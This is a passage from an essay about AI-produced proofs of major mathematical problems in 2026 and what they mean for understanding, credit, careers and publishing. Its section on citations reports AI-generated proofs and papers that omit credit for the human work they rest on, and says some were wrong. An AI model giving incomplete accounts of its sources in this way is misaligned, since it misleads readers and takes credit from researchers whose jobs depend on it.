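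In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a certified answer is not a solution, because a proof has to give people insight. This seems too strong. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved are now theorems. Volunteers have already combined his Lean code with an earlier formal proof to establish Robin's inequality, a limit on how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. They didn't need to understand the proof to do so. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certified answer is only part of what people wanted from the problem.

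On 3 September, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how to simulate fluids, so an answer would make little practical difference to them. Its value would come from the methods people developed while looking for it.

### Why the length is misleading, and who can shorten it

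People have always needed time to understand long proofs, and they still don't fully understand some of them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Business Standard notes that we still lack a satisfying reason why four is enough. In the 1980s Tadeusz Bałaban worked on the fine-grid problem for Yang–Mills theory in a long series of papers that are notoriously hard to read. A few weeks of confusion over the Riemann hypothesis would be normal for a human proof of the same importance.

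There is also less to understand than the 17 million lines suggest. Formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones, by a ratio called the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but Lean also requires the theorem's proof. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories not yet in Lean's library.

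Alpöge had made the proof seem even more daunting by writing that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke and that he had let the length grow because he finds big numbers funny. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was about 60,000 pages.

On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter proof of the same theorems, called *grh-lean*. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines with explanatory notes. Volunteers had cut only about 8% of the original by deleting unused code, so most of the reduction came from rewriting the argument. Rubinstein's group checked the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it.

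Jay estimates that 76,000 lines might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Both estimates are rough because compact code packs more into each line, but specialists can read a proof of a few hundred pages.

AI is also helping people write explanations. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to prepare a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, which grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide doesn't yet explain the hardest part, which it reduces to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive introduction to the zeta function for readers with no background. It is useful but explains the Riemann hypothesis more than the proof.

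Lean can confirm a theorem but not whether an explanation of this kind describes the proof correctly, so a person who knows the subject has to compare the two. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper shows how far they can differ. Mathematicians are interested in these proofs, and hundreds of them filled a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

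Understanding AI reports that Litt, describing what might happen if machines proved everything, imagined a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any of them. He thought mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would start asking questions at once. Thurston's experience is a reason for caution, however. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, much faster than he explained them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died out.

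Alpöge expects a much simpler proof of the Riemann hypothesis and has promised to write one up properly. People explained the Jacobian map in a few days because its ideas were old and simple and its formula was short. If specialists can explain the Riemann proof within a year or two, it will have followed much the same course as a difficult human proof, but if they still depend on Lean by then, Tao's July prediction will have come true in a much more lasting way.

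## Choosing problems, giving credit and the work of mathematicians

Fable's disproof is not evidence that AI can choose problems, because people chose this one. Kraus and Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, Smale put it on his list of important problems, and Mathew suggested it to Alpöge. Still, mathematicians train, find jobs and earn credit largely by solving problems, so AI that solves them changes the profession even if people go on choosing them.

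### Asking good questions

Picking a famous open problem takes much less skill than posing a new one that other people will still want to solve decades later. Smale's list is public, and an AI company can try its model on every problem there.

Buzzard told Roytburg that people had tried to get machines to generate questions and that the machines were "abysmal" at it. Their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. For example, the question of whether the millionth digit of π is even has a definite answer, but nobody would learn much from it.

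Buzzard also pointed out that the field's great problems are named after the people who posed them, not those who settled them. The Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern, but the Jacobian conjecture fits less well, because it is usually named after Jacobi's determinant rather than Kraus or Keller.

In a June essay for Boston Review, Michael Harris of Columbia describes one way mathematicians recognise a good question, which Gowers calls the "no-coincidence principle". If something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there should be a reason for it, and mathematicians look for that reason. Within a day of the disproof, they were asking why the determinant of Alpöge's map is constant, and van Dobben de Bruyn then asked which other spaces behave in the same way. These questions seem to have come from people, although AI supplied some of the answers.

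Computers have long helped people pose questions, and in the two examples here people decided where to look. Harris recalls that in the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a machine with five kilobytes of memory to study cubic equations in two variables. They noticed a pattern in the results and turned it into one of the most influential conjectures in number theory. More recently, Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences trained a simple neural network on data about Calabi–Yau manifolds, the high-dimensional shapes that string theorists study. He says in Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?* that the network predicted some of their features with remarkable accuracy, though it had no knowledge of geometry.

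There seems to be no published test from 2026 of how well language models pose mathematical conjectures. The nearest tests of judgement concern AI research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the model did little better than chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much better result, with Claude Opus 5.5 choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight AI research tasks. But the researchers set the goals for those tasks, and running an experiment soon showed whether it was a good choice, whereas mathematicians have no comparable way to check whether a question is worth ten years of work.

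Claude's August result on the zeta function is a small sign that models can at least adjust a question. Sumner had asked it to settle the Riemann hypothesis and gave little guidance, so the model probably chose on its own to pursue the easier goal of improving a known bound. It didn't have to invent that goal, because mathematicians had been improving the same bound for decades.

Gowers expects AI to pose problems and build theories eventually. In his 26 July blog post, *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he writes that this could happen within two or three years, but that mathematicians may get lucky and have longer. Buzzard's remark is also from July, and another limit on AI that he described that month, concerning long proofs, held for only weeks.

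Mathematicians are unlikely to run out of questions. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, imagines AI solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connect number theory with other fields. He thinks saying that this had "solved number theory" would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

### Why junior mathematicians have more to lose

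Mathew told Roytburg that the change was unsettling "especially for junior mathematicians". Her article doesn't include his reasons, but other mathematicians have since given theirs, some of which concern how people learn to do research.

Supervisors often give students a problem mainly to develop their skills, as 25 winners of the Fields Medal explain in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Tao posted on his blog on 11 September. Gowers didn't sign it, but he agrees on this point and gives an example from his own childhood in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with cubes, hoping to show that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never itself a cube, and wrote out the differences:

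| Sequence | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you end up with n! (6 for cubes) repeated forever. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

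Gowers didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So a student can learn from a problem that a person or a machine has already solved. But a doctoral thesis has to contain something new, so it needs an open problem within reach of a beginner, and these are the problems a model is most likely to solve first. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT write that a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they argue that mathematicians would have to change how they work even if AI stopped improving today.

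Gowers has twice seen a model solve, on the first attempt, a problem that he liked and had thought hard about. Both times he was working with much younger collaborators, who had prompted the model with his approval. He compares it to having the rug pulled from under his feet, though he was also pleased to see the problems solved. He already has a Fields Medal and a chair at Cambridge, but a younger mathematician in the same position may lose the paper that would have led to a job.

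In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, explains why this is new. Stronger mathematicians could always have solved the problems he works on, but their time was limited, which left room for everyone else. A model that anyone can run has no such limit. Sadhukhan also expects papers to become poor evidence of ability, since a school student might obtain an excellent one while understanding almost none of it.

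Students were already worried about jobs. Harris wrote in June that the United States had lost 200 doctoral places in mathematics this year, which he blames on cuts to graduate programmes, not AI. Anyone measuring how AI affects mathematical careers will have to separate its effects from those of these budget problems.

In October an undergraduate who had hoped for an academic career wrote to the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo for advice. Lozano-Robledo (2026) published the message in *What should we tell our students?* and told students to keep calm and carry on studying mathematics. He also noted that they were making decisions now. Reassuring them is difficult because somebody who starts a doctorate in 2026 will look for a job around 2031, and nobody knows what models will be able to do by then.

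The medallists' declaration describes students as one of the profession's most precious resources, nurtured "with great care". Pachter (2026) replies in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that mathematics had not been nurturing its students or ideas with great care before AI arrived.

Calegari thinks mathematicians should concentrate on hiring, publishing and training, which they control far more than they control trillion-dollar companies. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely less on papers and more on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work when they hire and teach. This would test understanding more directly, but talking to an applicant takes much longer than reading a list of publications. It could also favour people who interview well or already know the committee.

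### How the announcement compares with the Leiden Declaration

On 2 June, seven weeks before Alpöge's post, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which sets out how people should announce results of this kind. The declaration grew out of a workshop of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16, including Harris and Naskręcki, spent eight months drafting it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and by late July more than 3,000 people had signed.

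It asks authors to disclose the tools and computing they used in a section of each paper. They should actively look for and credit the work that made a result possible, because models often return ideas without citing their sources. If they can't trace those sources, they should say so. People should keep all the credit and all the responsibility for errors. Press releases and blog posts can support a peer-reviewed publication but can't replace one.

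Alpöge's post did well on some of these points and badly on others:

| What the declaration asks for | What Alpöge's post did |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of tools and computing | Named the model, but gave no prompts or running time |
| Credit for earlier work | Thanked Mathew for the question, but cited no earlier mathematics |
| Credit for people, not automated systems | Thanked Fable as a "close friend" |
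| Peer-reviewed publication | Announced the result on X |
| Enough information for others to check the result | Gave the complete formula |

The last row matters most for whether the result is true. The declaration objects to press releases and blog posts partly because they often leave out what other researchers need to evaluate a claim. Alpöge's formula was enough for researchers to evaluate this one. But a referee would probably have asked about earlier work, and perhaps about how Alpöge found the example. Those questions remain hard to answer because the reasoning trace is still unpublished.

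The declaration also objects to such announcements because companies use particular mathematical tasks to advertise the general reasoning ability of their products. The post made no claim about general reasoning ability, but it drew wide attention to a product that Anthropic sells.

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop and agrees with most of the declaration, but he didn't sign it. He doubts that people should always keep the credit. No person has claimed credit for OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, and he thinks that is right. He sees little use in letting authors withhold their papers from training data, since nearly all of them post their work online.

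Gowers proposes a different way to share credit. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and a second person works out what the solution means and explains it to everyone else, he thinks the second person should get most of the credit. That credit would resemble the gratitude people feel towards the author of a beautiful textbook.

By this rule, much of the credit for the Jacobian result would go to Jiang, Speyer, Tao and van Dobben de Bruyn, although Alpöge and Fable got the headlines. We don't know how much Alpöge did, so we can't say how closely he resembles the first person in the example. Even under Gowers's system, there is a practical reason for disclosure, because nobody can divide credit fairly without knowing who did what.

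### A correct proof can still lack citations

Lean can detect a false step in a proof, but not an idea taken from somebody else without acknowledgment. As formal verification settled doubts about whether the later AI results were correct, complaints about credit became more prominent.

Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. He also said that they were atrociously written and violated the community's expectations about attribution, and that some were wrong. In November five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier human work the proof rests on had not received proper credit.

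The Yang–Mills finding is the more serious of the two, because it concerns one carefully examined result rather than a release of hundreds. If five experts have to supply the missing history, a company saves its own time by taking up theirs. Readers also use citations to find out where an idea came from and where to learn more about it, which is especially useful when a proof is hard to follow.

Gowers thinks the problem of credit may fade, because models may get better at naming their sources and mathematicians may care less about who owns a theorem. He points out that astronomers manage even though most stars have no name. But the comparison is weaker during the transition, while committees still hire people on the strength of their published results. A young mathematician whose work a model uses without citation loses credit that could help them get a job.

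Journals and preprint servers face a simpler problem, the volume of submissions. On 1 October arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions across all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

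Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. A limit per person reduces submissions from the most prolific authors but not the number of new authors, and AI has made it easier for more people to write a paper. The limit also has little effect on companies. At two papers a month, one person would need about 30 years to post everything in OpenAI's October release on arXiv, but a company can publish elsewhere.

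Harris warned in June that peer review could not cope with a flood of plausible papers. Gowers dislikes the current journal system and would be glad if the flood ended it, as long as something else kept the literature organised.

### From Philadelphia to the Royal Society

The International Congress of Mathematicians opened in Philadelphia four days after Alpöge's post. Coda Story quotes an unnamed professor who called Tsimerman's move to OpenAI "a dick move". But Tsimerman fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and he was going there to work on safety.

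In a public lecture at the congress on 24 July, Tao assumed that AI tools would keep improving and argued that there would soon be little point in people solving problems themselves. He said people would still have to understand why AI's proofs are correct and explain them to others, and he urged mathematicians to plan for this.

Others at the congress, and some who stayed away, rejected the idea that mathematicians should adapt. Harris told Coda Story that resistance to any use of AI in mathematics was growing, especially among the young. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York argued in an essay that mathematicians don't need AI and should use their authority to oppose its development. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto had helped organise a boycott of the congress over the war in Iran and the risks to visitors. She complained that AI companies received invitations while most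 African mathematicians who tried to attend couldn't get visas.

Tao's position changed over the summer. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before, but by September thought the situation had deteriorated markedly. He was one of the medallists who signed the declaration three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. They wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies were announcing solutions too quickly to write them up properly or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week.

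Gowers disagreed about the purpose of mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. The Jacobian disproof was valuable on the first day to people who mainly wanted to know whether the conjecture was true, but those who mainly wanted to understand Keller maps got most of its value from the explanations that followed.

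Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects on other grounds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. He expects AI's proofs to be interpreted by whole communities too. The comparison is fair on length, but people wrote each part of the classification, and a reader who got stuck could ask them what they had been thinking.

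A second September letter, separate from the medallists' declaration, was about AI's danger to humanity rather than credit or careers. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They asked the society to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

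The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* argues mainly that mathematicians can judge AI's progress in their own field for themselves, whereas people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies that sell it. Green (2026) summarises this argument in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. The letter supports it by stating that none of the signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. According to the letter, the leading models had gone in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. The Jacobian disproof falls within those months.

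Mathematicians are well placed to confirm that this progress was real. It is less clear that it shows how dangerous AI is, because a model can check its work much more easily in mathematics than in most other areas. The Leiden Declaration warned against using mathematical tasks to measure general ability when companies do so to sell products, and the same caution applies when people do so to raise an alarm. Still, the change was fast enough to surprise even people who follow the field closely, which is a good reason to take the alarm seriously.

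Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. The society held a meeting on 29 October that filled its lecture hall with about 300 people and drew at least 700 more online (Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). Ben Green, one of the organisers, opened it by saying that mathematics might be entering a golden age but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*).

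### What would be left for people to do

Harris thinks the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. He calls mathematics one of the last examples of unalienated labour, work that people do for its own sake and whose results they keep and share. He quotes Pierre Deligne, who chose the profession when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Harris contrasts this with an offer his department received in January of $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model, where the results of the work would belong to a company.

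In the same essay, Harris describes a nightmare that many mathematicians shared, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that nobody understands. Five months later, Alpöge released a proof many times that length, though the shorter rewritten version suggests that such proofs may not stay incomprehensible.

He, by contrast, is not worried that AI might prove the great theorems. "I just want to know the answers," he says. He thinks people will still be needed to interpret results and decide what is interesting. He also expects AI to make mathematics more human, because specialists who can't follow each other's work can talk about data and patterns. He describes AI as the ultimate library. A colleague once had a technical question about the monster group, an enormous algebraic structure. Experts couldn't answer it immediately, but a language model pointed to a theorem in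 an old treatise.

The history of the Jacobian conjecture supports He's point about the library. Campbell's and Orevkov's theorems had together pointed to three-to-one maps in three dimensions since 1987, and a mathematician with a tool that connected old results might have investigated those maps sooner.

Gowers's main fear is that nobody would be able to use such a library. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and it would take decades to revive the subject. AI could lead to the same result more slowly if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. The literature would be much larger than it is today, but almost all of it would go unread, as forgotten areas do now.

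This is a serious problem for He's view. He compares mathematics to the music of Bach, which he can enjoy all day without having composed it. But Bach can move someone with no training, whereas most theorems mean nothing to a person who hasn't studied for years. The people He relies on to interpret AI's results would need the same long training that Gowers fears they will abandon.

Gowers also doubts that explaining mathematics will stay a human job. He once suggested that future mathematicians could select the best of AI's work and write books about it, but then asked himself why a later model couldn't write a better book for each reader. Jiang credited "GPT" with one of the first geometric explanations of Alpöge's map, so models have already begun to do the explaining that Tao, in his lecture, reserved for people.

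If so, the case for training mathematicians can't depend on finding a task that AI will never manage. Sadhukhan argues instead that if powerful AI systems malfunction or somebody misuses them, we will need people who can work out what is happening without asking the systems. That argument would justify paying for a community of experts even if they never again proved a theorem before AI did, but it would not by itself make anyone want to join.
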